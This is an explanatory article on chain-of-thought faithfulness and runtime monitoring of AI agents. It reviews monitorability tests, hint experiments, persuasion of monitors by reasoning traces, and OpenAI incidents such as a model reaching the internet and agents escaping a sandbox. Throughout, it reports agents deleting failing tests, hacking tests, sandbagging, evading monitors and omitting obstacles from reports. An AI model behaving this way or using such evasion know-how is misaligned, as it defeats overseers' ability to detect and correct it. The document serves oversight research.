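Activations are the numbers a model computes at each token and layer. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run into another and see what changes. This lets them change what information the model uses from the written text without editing the text.

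*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) runs a model on a question with and without a trace. It copies activations from the run without a trace into the positions of the trace's words, and measures how much the probability of the correct answer drops. As a control, it does the same at an equal number of random positions outside the trace. A larger drop at the trace's positions shows that the answer depends on them, but not that the model used any particular step as written.

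Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, designed a stricter test. They gave small Qwen3 models chains of two to six lookups and had them write down each intermediate result. The facts were made up, so the models could not recall them from training. For each step, the researchers changed one fact to give the step a different result, ran the model on the changed version, and copied the activations at the new result into the original run. Because the facts were artificial, they knew which final answer should follow, and they counted a change only if the model switched to that answer.

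In the larger model, with 4 billion parameters, 76.9% of patches produced the predicted answer, compared with 11.3% of patches at random positions. Editing the written text of the same steps produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness, and that researchers should treat its results as an upper limit. The size of the overstatement is uncertain. When they patched the original fact in the prompt, which the model had no other way of knowing, the answer changed as predicted in only 83% of cases. Patching therefore misses some real dependence, which may account for part of the gap between the two methods.

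A hard task doesn't guarantee that a model depends on the text. In the smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, the share of steps that passed the patching test fell from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six, even though the researchers used only runs with correct answers. Both models are small and the task is artificial, so the percentages may not carry over to leading models or ordinary reasoning. Patching also requires access to a model's internals, which customers of closed models don't have.

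### Three kinds of monitorability test

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. The definition covers both the agent and the monitor, so either could cause a bad result. OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three types, spanning 24 environments.

In an **intervention** test, researchers make a controlled change, such as adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can find signs of the change's influence in the trace. Planted-hint tests of faithfulness use the same manipulation, but researchers label each trace faithful or unfaithful instead of scoring a monitor over many runs.

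A **process** test uses a problem with few possible solutions, such as one in mathematics that requires certain theorems. Experts list the solutions in advance, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.

In an **outcome-property** test, the monitor must use the reasoning to predict a feature of the output that researchers can check reliably, such as whether code cheats.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of these datasets and explained why OpenAI doesn't test for faithfulness instead. They consider full faithfulness hard or even impossible to measure in practice, and stricter than necessary. For example, a model that multiplies large numbers may never write that 2 × 2 = 4. Its trace is then incomplete, but a monitor that has also learned this fact can still follow the calculation.

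The g-mean² score is the true-positive rate multiplied by the true-negative rate. A monitor that flags everything has a true-positive rate of 1 and a true-negative rate of 0, so it scores 0. One that flags half of cases at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This improves on accuracy, which can give a high score to a monitor that never flags a rare behaviour.

However, the product of the true-positive and true-negative rates doesn't show which kind of mistake the monitor makes. A monitor with a true-positive rate of 99% and a true-negative rate of 90% scores 0.891, and so does one with the two rates reversed. An alarm from the first monitor multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by 99 ÷ 10, or about 10, while the absence of an alarm divides them by 90 ÷ 1, or 90. For the second monitor, an alarm multiplies the odds by 90 and the absence of one divides them by about 10. Anyone choosing a monitor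 for a particular use therefore needs both rates as well as the score.

Scores from different types of test also measure different things. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) ran six of the released tests on 12 models to see whether models that can control their traces on request are harder to monitor. The answer depended on the test and the kind of control. For process tests, the paper reported only the true-positive rate because there are no clear negative cases. When a model gets a problem wrong, nobody can tell whether it ignored the known solution or tried it and made a mistake.

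### The hint calculation

Suppose a model chooses option B in 30% of runs without a hint, and in 60% of runs with a hint that points to B. The difference of 30 percentage points is the total effect. Dividing it by the rate with the hint gives the smallest share of B answers that must be due to the hint:

(0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5.

Of the 60 B answers in 100 runs with the hint, at least 30 are therefore due to it, though nobody can tell which.

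The score makes an allowance for this. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) writes it as a formula:

credit = min(share of B answers flagged ÷ share due to the hint, 1).

A monitor that flags 24 of the 60 answers, or 40%, gets a credit of 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. One that flags 30 gets full credit, even if those are the 30 answers the model would have given anyway. The allowance becomes far too generous when the effect is small. If the hint raises the share of B answers from 30% to 31%, only 1 in 31 of those answers must be due to it, and a monitor gets full credit for flagging one of every 31.

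Guan and colleagues therefore discard questions on which the hint has no clear effect. They originally kept every question with a positive measured effect, but when a hint does nothing, about half of the measurements come out positive by chance. They now run each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. They use 18 runs of each kind to decide whether to keep the question, and the other 12 of each to score the monitor. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies the same tests to another developer's model, explains that the runs are split because reusing the same ones would favour questions on which chance had exaggerated the effect.

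The change affected at least one result. During a long training run at OpenAI, the model mostly stopped responding to the intervention used in a test for sandbagging. Its scores then reflected noise, but they appeared to fall, as if the model were learning to hide what it was doing. From about step 600 onward, fewer questions qualified under the new rule than the 10% Guan and colleagues require to report a score.

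The new rule keeps a question only if its measured effect exceeds 1.96 times the standard error. For the hint that raises B from 30% to 60%, the standard error with 18 runs of each kind is √((0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 18), or about 0.16, so the measured effect must exceed about 31 points. A question with a true effect of 30 points would pass only about half the time.

### Problems with the released tests

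Outside researchers who worked with the released tests published a critique in August 2026. They ran the hint tests on three open reasoning models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On average, 16–24% of the questions from AIME (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science) passed the filter, compared with 3–5% of those from MATH, another mathematics benchmark. They redrew the runs 100 times to see how stable the selection was. For the largest model, 6 of the 500 MATH questions passed every time and 461 never passed.

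None of the MATH results would meet Guan and colleagues' 10% threshold for reporting. The questions that remain also differ from model to model, so a comparison between two models on AIME may use two different sets of questions. Stronger hints would keep more questions, but a hint that changes one model's answers may not change another's.

The critique also found that some coding tasks described as impossible could be solved. These tasks limit running time or program length so strictly that the agent supposedly can't pass the tests honestly, so the evaluation counts any pass as cheating. Each limit is the running time or length of a reference solution divided by some factor. Reference solutions are often written for readability, so much shorter ones may exist. In one task, the reference had 1,317 characters and the limit was 96, and the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid solution in 93.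 The evaluation would penalize a monitor for correctly judging that solution honest.

Stricter limits cause a different problem because they make it less clear what counts as cheating. Given a limit of 20 characters, the model raised it to 2,000 in the test file and then wrote a working program within the new limit. An agent might reasonably take such a low limit for a typo, though it should have asked. When the researchers counted only clearer cases as cheating, the geometric mean of the monitor's two rates rose by about 17 percentage points on the length tasks, so the score depends heavily on how they define cheating.

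Their broadest objection is that only outcome-property tests directly measure whether a monitor can catch misbehaviour. Intervention tests measure how well a model reports influences on its answer, and process tests measure how fully it spells out its steps. This is mostly right, although Guan and colleagues use an intervention to test for sandbagging, which is a form of misbehaviour. Still, a good score on harmless hints is weak evidence that a monitor would notice an agent deleting a failing test. OpenAI calls it an open question how well tests without misbehaviour predict real failures.

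Outcome-property tests are also the hardest to keep finding cases for. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) tested DiffusionGemma, a variant of Google's Gemma, on the only such dataset it found in the public release. The model never misbehaved, so the monitor had nothing to catch. This will become more common as models behave better. Records of real incidents would help, but developers hold most of them.

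### A jury that failed and a monitor that succeeded

Two case studies by Li and colleagues show how results for one property can mislead people about the other. In the first, they gave DeepSeek-14B, an open reasoning model, 200 pieces of code and asked it whether each contained a security flaw, what kind, and whether an attacker could exploit it.

The first test was whether the model's stated reasoning could be found in its activations. The model read its own analyses, and simple classifiers, called probes, were trained to tell from its activations whether the text contained certain steps, such as identifying a flaw. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.98. But classifiers given only the words did about as well, so the probes may only have detected what the model was reading.

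A causal test gave somewhat better, though still modest, evidence that something connected with the stated step influences the answer. Li and colleagues suppressed the pattern of activations associated with identifying a flaw while the model worked on 59 tasks. The model's verdict changed in 15 of them, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. In 13 of the 27 cases where the model had originally identified a flaw, it no longer did so. These effects are near the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.051 and 0.034), and only 36 of the 59 pairs of verdicts were readable enough to compare.

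Next, a jury of three OpenAI models graded the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury was given the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. On 59 tasks held back for testing, its grades matched the human grade 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. The jury also fell below this baseline on the analyses of two other models. Across the three models, it graded only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. A second human expert who saw the same material agreed moderately well with the first, so people could do the task with some consistency.

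Unfaithful traces alone therefore can't explain the jury's failure, since it had enough information to judge the analyses without relying on the model's honesty. Li and colleagues deliberately included many cases that monitors tend to get wrong, so 42% is not an estimate of the jury's ordinary accuracy. A jury drawn from three companies did beat the baseline at separating fully correct analyses from the rest, although one of its members returned few usable votes. The study also concerns technical correctness, which is usually harder to judge than whether an agent intends to cheat.

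In the other case study, the monitor succeeded. Li and colleagues took 398 questions and added to each a false claim that an expert endorsed a particular wrong option. The model chose that option 112 times. In 48 of those cases it had answered correctly without the claim, so the claim had plausibly changed its answer. A monitor then received the question, the trace, the model's answer and the correct answer for 22 cases, half of them changed by the claim, and correctly classified all 22 as changed or unchanged.

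With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 100%. A bigger weakness is that every changed case ended in the expert's wrong option and every unchanged case in the correct one. A rule based only on the answer would also have scored 22 out of 22, so the result does not show that the trace helped. A better comparison would include cases in which the model chose the same wrong option for reasons unrelated to the expert.

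Li and colleagues also tried to find where in the model the expert's claim took effect. They copied activations from runs without the claim into runs with it and measured how far this restored the model's preference for the correct answer. One search over layers and positions found promising places, but patching them restored the changed cases no more than the controls, and the same was true for cases left out of the search. The other four tests found no selective effect either. The influence may be spread across the network, or the methods may be too weak to find it. About 73% of the traces they examined mentioned the claim, but without a known mechanism they could not check whether those mentions described its effect accurately.

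### Licensing statements

Li and colleagues propose that researchers attach a licensing statement to every claim about oversight to distinguish such results. The statement identifies the intended use, the property claimed, the text examined, the monitor or method, and the comparison. It also lists each link the claim needs and marks it as supported by a test, unsupported by a test, or assumed. A conclusion is licensed if tests support all the links it needs, conditionally licensed if some are assumed and none is unsupported, and not licensed if any is unsupported.

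The example below is for the coding agent that deleted a refund test. The audit and its figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Aims | Flag runs in which the agent deletes a test that its code still fails; tell customers why it did so |
| Scope | This agent, in 200 runs in which it deleted a test. Engineers restored each test and ran it: 100 failed and 100 passed |
| Properties | Monitorability for the flags, causal faithfulness for the explanations |
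| Text examined | Raw traces |
| Monitor | A named model with a fixed prompt, which sees the task and the trace |
| Comparison | A rule that flags every deletion. It catches all 100 bad runs but also flags all 100 harmless ones, so it scores 0 |
| Model to trace | **Unsupported.** Adding a deadline to the task made bad deletions more common, but few traces mention the deadline |
| Trace to output | **Assumed.** Engineers could test it by editing the traces and letting the agent continue |
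| Trace to monitor | **Supported.** The monitor flags 90 of the bad runs and 5 of the harmless ones, so it scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 |
| Licensed | Sending flagged deletions to an engineer |
| Conditionally licensed | Preventing deletions by correcting the agent's written plan |
| Not licensed | Telling customers that the trace gives the agent's reason |

The sample includes harmless deletions so that the action alone is not enough to tell good runs from bad ones. Any success must therefore come from the trace, which avoids the weakness of the 22-case test.

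The format records whether a test supported a link, but not whether the result is good enough for the purpose. The hypothetical monitor misses 10 of 100 bad runs, which may be acceptable when engineers use it to find cases for review, but not when they ship any code it doesn't flag.

Under Li and colleagues' rules, a company could also get a better verdict by never running the deadline experiment. If a test is inconclusive, they count the link as unsupported, which rules out any conclusion that needs it, whereas an untested link can still support a conditional conclusion. It would be fairer to treat a link with an inconclusive test as assumed, report the result next to it, and reserve "unsupported" for links that tests found evidence against.

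## Catching misbehaviour while an agent is running

A runtime monitor checks an agent's work while the agent is still doing it. Its alarm indicates that something is going wrong now, which is useful because a person or program still has time to step in.

### How an alarm comes about

The first choice in setting up a monitor is what it can see. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues behind OpenAI's 13 monitorability evaluations, compares three options. An action-only monitor sees the agent's tool calls (the commands it sends to other software), their results and the final answer. A trace-only monitor sees only the reasoning. A full-context monitor, the kind OpenAI generally uses in practice, sees all of this. With the coding agent that deleted a refund test, an action-only monitor would see the deletion and the closing message "All tests now pass", while a trace-only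 monitor would see the agent compare a long repair with a quick deletion.

The wording of the question given to the monitor also matters. In one of OpenAI's tests, an agent received a copy of the company's own code, an ordinary task and a second, harmful task. The monitor did not see the harmful instruction and had to look for credible signs of sabotage. It often flagged runs in which the agent had tried the harmful task and failed, which the evaluation counted as false alarms. A safety team would surely want to know about failed attempts, so it should ask the monitor whether the agent attempted sabotage. The team should also tell the monitor what to do when an agent considers cheating but decides against it.

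The threshold is how suspicious a run must look before the monitor raises an alarm, and in practice it depends on how many alarms people can handle. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 harmless runs a day and its staff can review 200 alarms a day. The threshold then has to be high enough that no more than 0.2% of harmless runs raise an alarm, and what matters is the monitor's true-positive rate at that threshold, meaning the share of bad runs it catches. Researchers often test monitors this way, by fixing the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic and reporting the true-positive rate. Guan and colleagues did not, and they expect their monitors to raise fewer false alarms in ordinary use than in the tests. They also report anecdotally that false alarms from similar monitors have not been a big problem on OpenAI's internal coding traffic.

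After an alarm, the system can block the action, pause the run or send the case to a person. Blocking works only if the monitor finishes reading before the action takes effect, so every action has to wait for it. That delay makes sense before an agent wipes a customer database, but less sense before it deletes a test, which an engineer can restore from the version history as long as somebody checks before the code ships.

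OpenAI combines these responses. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that probes first check the model's activations for suspicious patterns. Reviewer models then read its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can go through the whole transcript to decide whether a person needs to intervene. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the system pages people who can stop the work, and the company has added similar monitoring wherever outside customers let Astra use tools, which takes significant computing power. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since built a central system, Control Room, that monitors models' tasks and can halt them.

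In September 2026, an OpenAI model that was supposed to be offline reached the live internet during training. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the training run didn't stop until about two and a half hours after the alert. Most of the delay therefore came after the alert, and a faster or more accurate monitor would have done little to shorten it.

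OpenAI also replayed the records of the July break-in at Hugging Face through its new system. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain them) and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Even a response as slow as September's would have left more than a day before the breach. But the replay is a fairly easy test, because OpenAI strengthened its monitoring after that incident and knew what it had missed. An unexpected internet connection also appears in the logs, so neither case shows how much the reasoning traces contributed.

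OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats monitoring as one of several layers of protection. OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitors during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave. As a model gains wider access, protection has to depend more on the model's own good behaviour and the controls around it.

### Why an alarm does not need a faithful trace

Detecting misbehaviour requires only a statistical link between text and behaviour, which a post-hoc trace can provide. To stop the misbehaviour, the text must also appear before the action takes effect. A post-hoc trace can easily meet this condition too, because the agent writes it after the model has in effect made its choice but before it sends the command.

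Guan and colleagues point out that any partial view of a model leaves out some of its computation. A list of actions leaves out nearly all of it, but people still consider actions worth monitoring.

Whether the argument holds depends on how the developer responds to the alarm. If the developer removes the offending sentence from a post-hoc trace and lets the agent continue, the agent will still delete the test, and the warning will be gone. Blocking, pausing and human review don't require the trace to influence what the agent does.

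Misbehaviour that takes no reasoning is a harder test of the argument. In one group of OpenAI's evaluations, missing information or broken tools made the task impossible, and the agent misbehaved if it claimed success or failed to admit that it couldn't do the task. Here Guan and colleagues found genuine misses, in which the trace showed no sign of the misbehaviour. Their explanation is that an agent doesn't need to reason to say it has finished. After a moderate search of the other misbehaviour tests, they found only misses that seemed to come from wrong labels. Genuine misses lower the share of misbehaviour that a monitor catches, which a developer can measure on known cases, but they don't make the monitor's alarms useless.

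Another of their experiments supports the argument more directly. They asked follow-up questions about the models' earlier behaviour and gave the monitor the reasoning that the models wrote in reply. This improved detection substantially in many of the test environments, though they call the finding preliminary. The new reasoning helped the monitor even though it cannot have caused the behaviour, which came first. The method would also suit a paused run, since the agent can answer questions while its next action is on hold.

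A faithful trace wouldn't guarantee that a monitor detects misbehaviour, either. Guan and colleagues give the example of a complete and accurate trace written in French and checked by a monitor that can't read French.

### What the trace adds to the actions

The best-known early evidence comes from OpenAI in March 2025. Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, to monitor a reasoning model during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The reasoning model had found two tricks that worked on many tasks: ending the program before the tests could run, and making the testing software skip them. It often wrote out its plan first, sometimes including the words "Let's hack". A monitor that could read the chain of thought caught 95% of these cases, compared with 60% for one that saw only the actions. Conditions were favourable because nobody had yet penalized the model for writing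 down such plans. The models involved are also now several generations old.

Guan and colleagues made a much broader comparison, testing four OpenAI models on the whole set of evaluations. On the tests that needed no tools, they added Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model, whose makers let customers see the raw reasoning. The monitor, GPT-5 Thinking, scored significantly higher when it was given only the reasoning trace than when it was given only the actions and final answers, however much reasoning the agents did. It generally scored highest when it was given all of this together.

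A monitor could do better without seeing what the agent did partly because of the mix of tests. An action log often contains little of what a monitor needs for the intervention and process tests, so the average overstates how much a trace helps in detecting whether an agent cheated. Monitors that read traces still caught a high share of the bad cases in the misbehaviour tests.

In one run on an impossible coding task, the agent considered interfering with the clock that timed its program and remarked in its trace that this was arguably cheating. A monitor can flag this run from the reasoning. In another run on the same task, the agent tampered with the tests and told the user it had made the fix, but its trace contained no sign of the decision. To catch this, a monitor has to examine the code, and it will do badly if it relies on the agent's message.

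The benefit also varies between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the least informative traces of the models tested, but monitoring its actions worked relatively well. Guan and colleagues caution that OpenAI's models may have scored well partly because the monitor was also an OpenAI model and could have shared their phrasing.

### Longer traces and stronger monitors

When Guan and colleagues let agents reason for longer, monitors generally caught more. Developers can often use a smaller model that reasons at length instead of a large one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is much easier to monitor but slightly less capable, a loss that Guan and colleagues call a monitorability tax. It also uses more computing power overall.

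More reasoning also helps the monitor. A weak monitor watching a strong agent did better when it could reason for longer, and it improved faster with added reasoning when it could read the agent's trace. Companies that can't afford to have their best model read everything can therefore keep the cheap monitor and let it reason for longer about the most important cases.

The length of the reasoning also seemed to matter during training. In two large OpenAI training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, average monitorability rose early and then mostly held steady, except for a temporary drop in the middle of the Codex Max run. These changes largely followed how much reasoning the models wrote. A short trace might leave out the relevant step, though the correlation doesn't establish that.

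GPT-6 Astra shows that a long chain of thought isn't enough to make a model monitorable. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, which reports "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" than for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the two models write the same amount, monitors usually do worse on Astra, even though they can also see its actions.

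OpenAI also ran adversarial tests that pushed Astra to avoid detection. OpenAI reports that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing, and sometimes got past them on certain sabotage tasks. These results show what the model can do under instruction. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety rules. Still, the adversarial results mean that detection rates from 2025 are out of date for the newest models.

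In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades trace monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. He adds that monitors that see both the trace and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

### When reading the trace makes a monitor worse

A monitor can perform worse when given more information, although an ideal one would ignore whatever didn't help. In a simulated security test by UK AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra had to flag logs in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of them when given only the record of actions, and 51% when also given the full reasoning trace. The test was part of the testing behind OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The figures here come from the Brazilian news outlet Exame (2026), which reports that the card gives neither the number of logs nor a reason for the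 decline.

If both conditions used the same logs, then at least 32 of every 100 violations were flagged when the monitor saw only the agent's actions but missed when it also saw the agent's reasoning. This is a large effect, unless the sample was tiny.

The miss rates alone don't show whether the monitor became worse at telling good runs from bad ones or just less likely to flag any run, which would also mean fewer false alarms. But fewer false alarms could not easily make up for the extra misses. With the trace, the monitor's true-positive rate was 49%, so its g-mean² score (the true-positive rate multiplied by the true-negative rate) could be at most 0.49, even with no false alarms. The action-only monitor had a true-positive rate of 81%, so it would score higher unless it wrongly flagged more than about 40% of harmless logs (0.81 × 0.6 ≈ 0.49).

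A possible explanation is that the agent's reasoning persuaded the monitor. Howe and Carroll (2025) studied this in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. They used reinforcement learning to train versions of a small open model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, each with a fixed tendency. One version learned to comply with harmful requests. Four others learned to favour risky options, safe options, immediate payoffs, and larger but later payoffs, respectively. Howe and Carroll then gave each trained model written principles that called for the opposite behaviour.

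As training went on, the models broke the principles more often, while producing arguments that this was acceptable. In one trace, the model's argument for writing a racist essay was that it would anger people, raise awareness and so help combat racism.

Howe and Carroll call this **motivated reasoning**, a psychology term for reasoning towards a conclusion chosen in advance, by stressing the points in its favour and playing down those against it. Motivated reasoning can still be faithful. If the model really did use that argument about the essay when writing it, the trace accurately records a bad argument, and an auditor who checked only for causal faithfulness would pass it. Howe and Carroll's experiments measured how slanted the reasoning was, so they don't show whether these traces were faithful.

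In the main experiments, the prompt asked the model for its view of the right answer before taking it through the principles, which might have encouraged it to make excuses. Howe and Carroll reply that the model could see the principles from the start. They also tried a more natural prompt that just told the model to follow the principles, and motivated reasoning usually increased there too, though less smoothly.

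To test how such reasoning affects a monitor, they had the original Llama model, without the extra training, judge whether each answer complied with the principles, once without the reasoning and once with it. They counted the violations that the monitor caught from the answer alone but approved after reading the reasoning. This count rose during training in all five versions.

That count includes only cases where the trace misled the monitor. The monitor may also have caught some violations only because it read the trace, so the count doesn't measure the net effect of reading it. It does show that the same monitor can reach the right verdict and then change to the wrong one.

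A more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was misled by the reasoning in only 0 to 2 of about 60 cases, no matter how long the agent had trained. The traces were the same, so whether their intent was readable depended on the monitor. The same Gemini model could also grade how motivated the reasoning was on a five-point scale, and its grade was within one point of a human's in 46 of 50 examples checked. Two other large models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused to score most of the responses to harmful requests. Anyone choosing a monitor should check for such refusals, since the transcripts a monitor refuses to score may be the ones that matter most.

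Persuasion is a less obvious explanation for the UK AISI result because the monitor was one of the strongest models available. The monitor and the agent came from the same family, so the agent's justifications may have been unusually persuasive to the monitor. The extra text may also have distracted it from the violation. Researchers could separate these explanations by rerunning the same logs, first with neutral text of equal length in place of the traces, and then with a monitor from another developer.

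### Running separate monitors

A trace can reveal a violation or make it look acceptable, so it makes sense to have one monitor judge the actions without the trace and another judge them with it. A single full-context monitor would not provide the judgment made without the trace, which was the better one in the UK AISI test.

In that test, the action-only monitor caught 81% of violations, so if an alarm from either monitor counts, the pair misses at most 19%. If the two monitors' misses were independent, the pair would miss about 10% (0.19 × 0.51). Counting either alarm also produces more false alarms, at a rate up to the sum of the two monitors' rates. For an automatic shutdown, a company might instead require both monitors to agree. That would reduce false alarms, but on these figures it would stop between 30% and 49% of violations, so it could only supplement human review.

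A disagreement between the monitors is informative too:

| Actions alone | With the trace | What may have happened | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | The action looks harmful and the reasoning fits | Pause the run, or block the action if it is hard to undo |
| Alarm | No alarm | The trace explains a harmless action, or the monitor accepted an excuse | A person examines the actions before reading the trace |
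| No alarm | Alarm | The harm does not show in the actions, or the agent considered something and dropped it | A person checks whether the agent went through with it |
| No alarm | No alarm | Nothing happened, or both monitors missed it | Let the run continue |

In the second row, it matters whether a reviewer reads the trace before or after looking at the action. A trace that persuaded a model might also persuade a tired engineer, and a reviewer who has already read a good reason for deleting a test will find it harder to judge the deletion on its merits.

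The action-only monitor has its own weakness, because it usually sees the agent's final message, which can mislead it. During training runs at OpenAI, Guan and colleagues found a small number of cases in which text in the final response fooled their monitors. The text seemed designed to win over the model grading the agent's work. According to Infobae, both GPT-6.2 models also leave obstacles out of their reports on their work more often than GPT-6 Astra did. A company could guard against this by giving one monitor only the commands and their results, without anything the agent wrote for a human reader.

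The usual objection to extra monitors is their cost. Howe and Carroll note that developers commonly use small models for monitoring because they are fast and cheap, but their results suggest that small models are also the easiest to persuade. A common compromise is to have a small monitor pass suspicious cases to a larger, more expensive one. But if the small monitor reads the trace and is persuaded by an excuse in it, the case never reaches the larger one. It would be safer for the small monitor to judge the actions alone and for the larger one to read the trace. In Howe and Carroll's experiment, this would have caught nearly all the cases in which the trace misled the small monitor, because that monitor had flagged them from the answer alone and the larger one was rarely misled.

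Using monitors from different model families is a further safeguard. Two monitors that each miss 20% of violations will together miss 4% if their mistakes are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same cases. Exame reports that UK AISI sees a risk of such shared blind spots when one model checks another from the same family. There is little direct evidence. In Howe and Carroll's experiment, the small monitor was the same model the agent had started from. The monitor that resisted persuasion came from another company, but it was also more capable and reasoned before judging, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. Using another family is still a reasonable precaution, since the possible gain is large and it mainly requires a second model.

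Outside evaluators may not be able to use another company's model to read the traces. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked UK AISI to process full reasoning traces only with OpenAI's own models, and that the institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. A developer that hides raw traces from competitors has a reason not to send them to a competitor's model. It could instead run another company's open-weight model on its own computers, so that the traces stay in-house.

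## When a trace written after the decision is good enough

Text that has no effect on a decision can still reveal it, because the model produces both from the same internal state. When the coding agent is about to delete the refund test, its activations may already reflect the purpose of the deletion, and that purpose can show in the next sentence it writes. Similarly, a falling barometer helps predict a storm without causing it, because a drop in air pressure causes both.

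A monitor can also detect a shortcut from what is missing in the trace. An agent that had really fixed the rounding bug would probably have opened the currency module, tried a change and checked the result. If the trace shows none of these steps but the tests now pass, the monitor has reason to be suspicious even if the agent never mentions the deletion. To avoid suspicion, the agent would have to invent convincing steps for a repair it never made, which is much harder than omitting one fact.

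### Four conditions

A post-hoc trace is good enough to act on if four things are true:

1. The text varies with the behaviour, so runs with the shortcut read differently from similar runs without it.
2. The claim is that something happened, rather than that nothing happened or that it happened for a particular reason.
3. Other evidence, such as a file, a log or a rerun, can confirm the claim.
4. Nothing rewards the model for hiding the behaviour.

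Developers can measure whether the text differs between good and bad runs that look alike by running a monitor on both, as in the audit of deleted tests. The measurement describes the model at the time of the test. If nothing rewards hiding, developers have some reason to expect the result to last.

Confirming alarms keeps false ones from causing much trouble, and each confirmed alarm adds a labelled case to the sample. The sample still lacks the cases the monitor missed, so somebody also has to check a random selection of runs that raised no alarm.

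### METR's clue study

METR's August 2025 study provides the most detailed evidence that a trace can be informative without being honest. It started from a planted-hint test that Anthropic had run on its own models. The questions were too hard for the models to answer unaided, so a model that answered correctly had presumably used the hint. METR reproduced Anthropic's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and then rebuilt the experiment to fix several weaknesses.

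One weakness of Anthropic's multiple-choice questions was that a model could guess the right answer. When METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on a set of such questions without any clue, the model got 52 wrong the first time and answered 16 of those correctly the second time. METR therefore assembled 199 hard maths problems whose answers were positive whole numbers. For each model, it kept only the problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts.

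The original clues were also very easy. METR wrote 131 clues of graded difficulty. The easiest state the answer, for example in a line of metadata. A harder one looks like a record of a software change and gives the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. In another, two colleagues discuss a brainteaser about a donkey eating pasta, and one mentions that adding 4 to the solution gives the target answer.

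To grade a clue, METR had the model answer about 100 variations of it without reasoning first, and estimated the probability the model gave to the right number. METR called a clue trivial if this probability was 99% or more, and said that it required a chain of thought if the probability was 1% or less. The three clues METR took from Anthropic were trivial for every model it tested. The earlier findings of unfaithfulness therefore came, at least in part, from cases where the models did not need to write anything about the clue.

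METR ran the experiment on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and the open model Qwen 3 235B. By default, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time and kept working on the maths. METR wrote an artificial prompt that labelled the maths problem unsolvable and the clue solvable, because studying only the runs in which a model chose to use a clue could have biased the results. A model might use a clue more readily when it can understand it at a glance. For the main results, METR kept only clues that a model used at least 95% of the time with this prompt.

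### Strict and relaxed faithfulness

METR scored the traces by two standards. Under **strict faithfulness**, the trace has to acknowledge the clue. Under **relaxed faithfulness**, it has to either acknowledge the clue or show every major step in working it out. The toy clue from earlier, 7 + 8 × 2, shows the difference:

| What the trace contains | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| "The image seems to indicate the answer might be 23" | Yes | Yes |
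| A dream about multiplying 8 by 2, then the addition of 7 | No | Yes |
| A divine inspiration that the answer is 23 | No | No |

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a trace is incomplete, not unfaithful, when it fails to name a hint. The relaxed standard is close to this view but looser, because it also accepts a trace that gives a false account of where the numbers came from. It is therefore a reasonable standard for detection, though a poor one for explanations.

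Models were unreliable by the strict standard, even on complex clues, but by the relaxed standard they were faithful more than 97% of the time when their chance of working out the clue without reasoning was 0.7 or lower. Among 21,272 runs where the clue required written reasoning, METR found only three, about 1 in 7,000, where the trace plausibly failed both tests. Those three may be mislabelled, because a model that failed a problem ten times might have solved it on the next try.

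At least one run is hard to explain. To solve the clue, the model had to add 59 to the length of the same Latin phrase, which gives 113. In its trace, the model wrote about sets of whole numbers, as the maths problem required, and broke off without mentioning the clue. It then answered 113, although METR's tests had indicated that it could not work out that clue without writing.

METR also built a detector by prompting OpenAI's o3 to decide whether a trace came from a run that used a clue. METR gave it the maths problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue or the original prompt. On prompts that METR had not used to develop it, the detector flagged 99.3% of runs that used a clue and did not flag 96.2% of runs that didn't use one.

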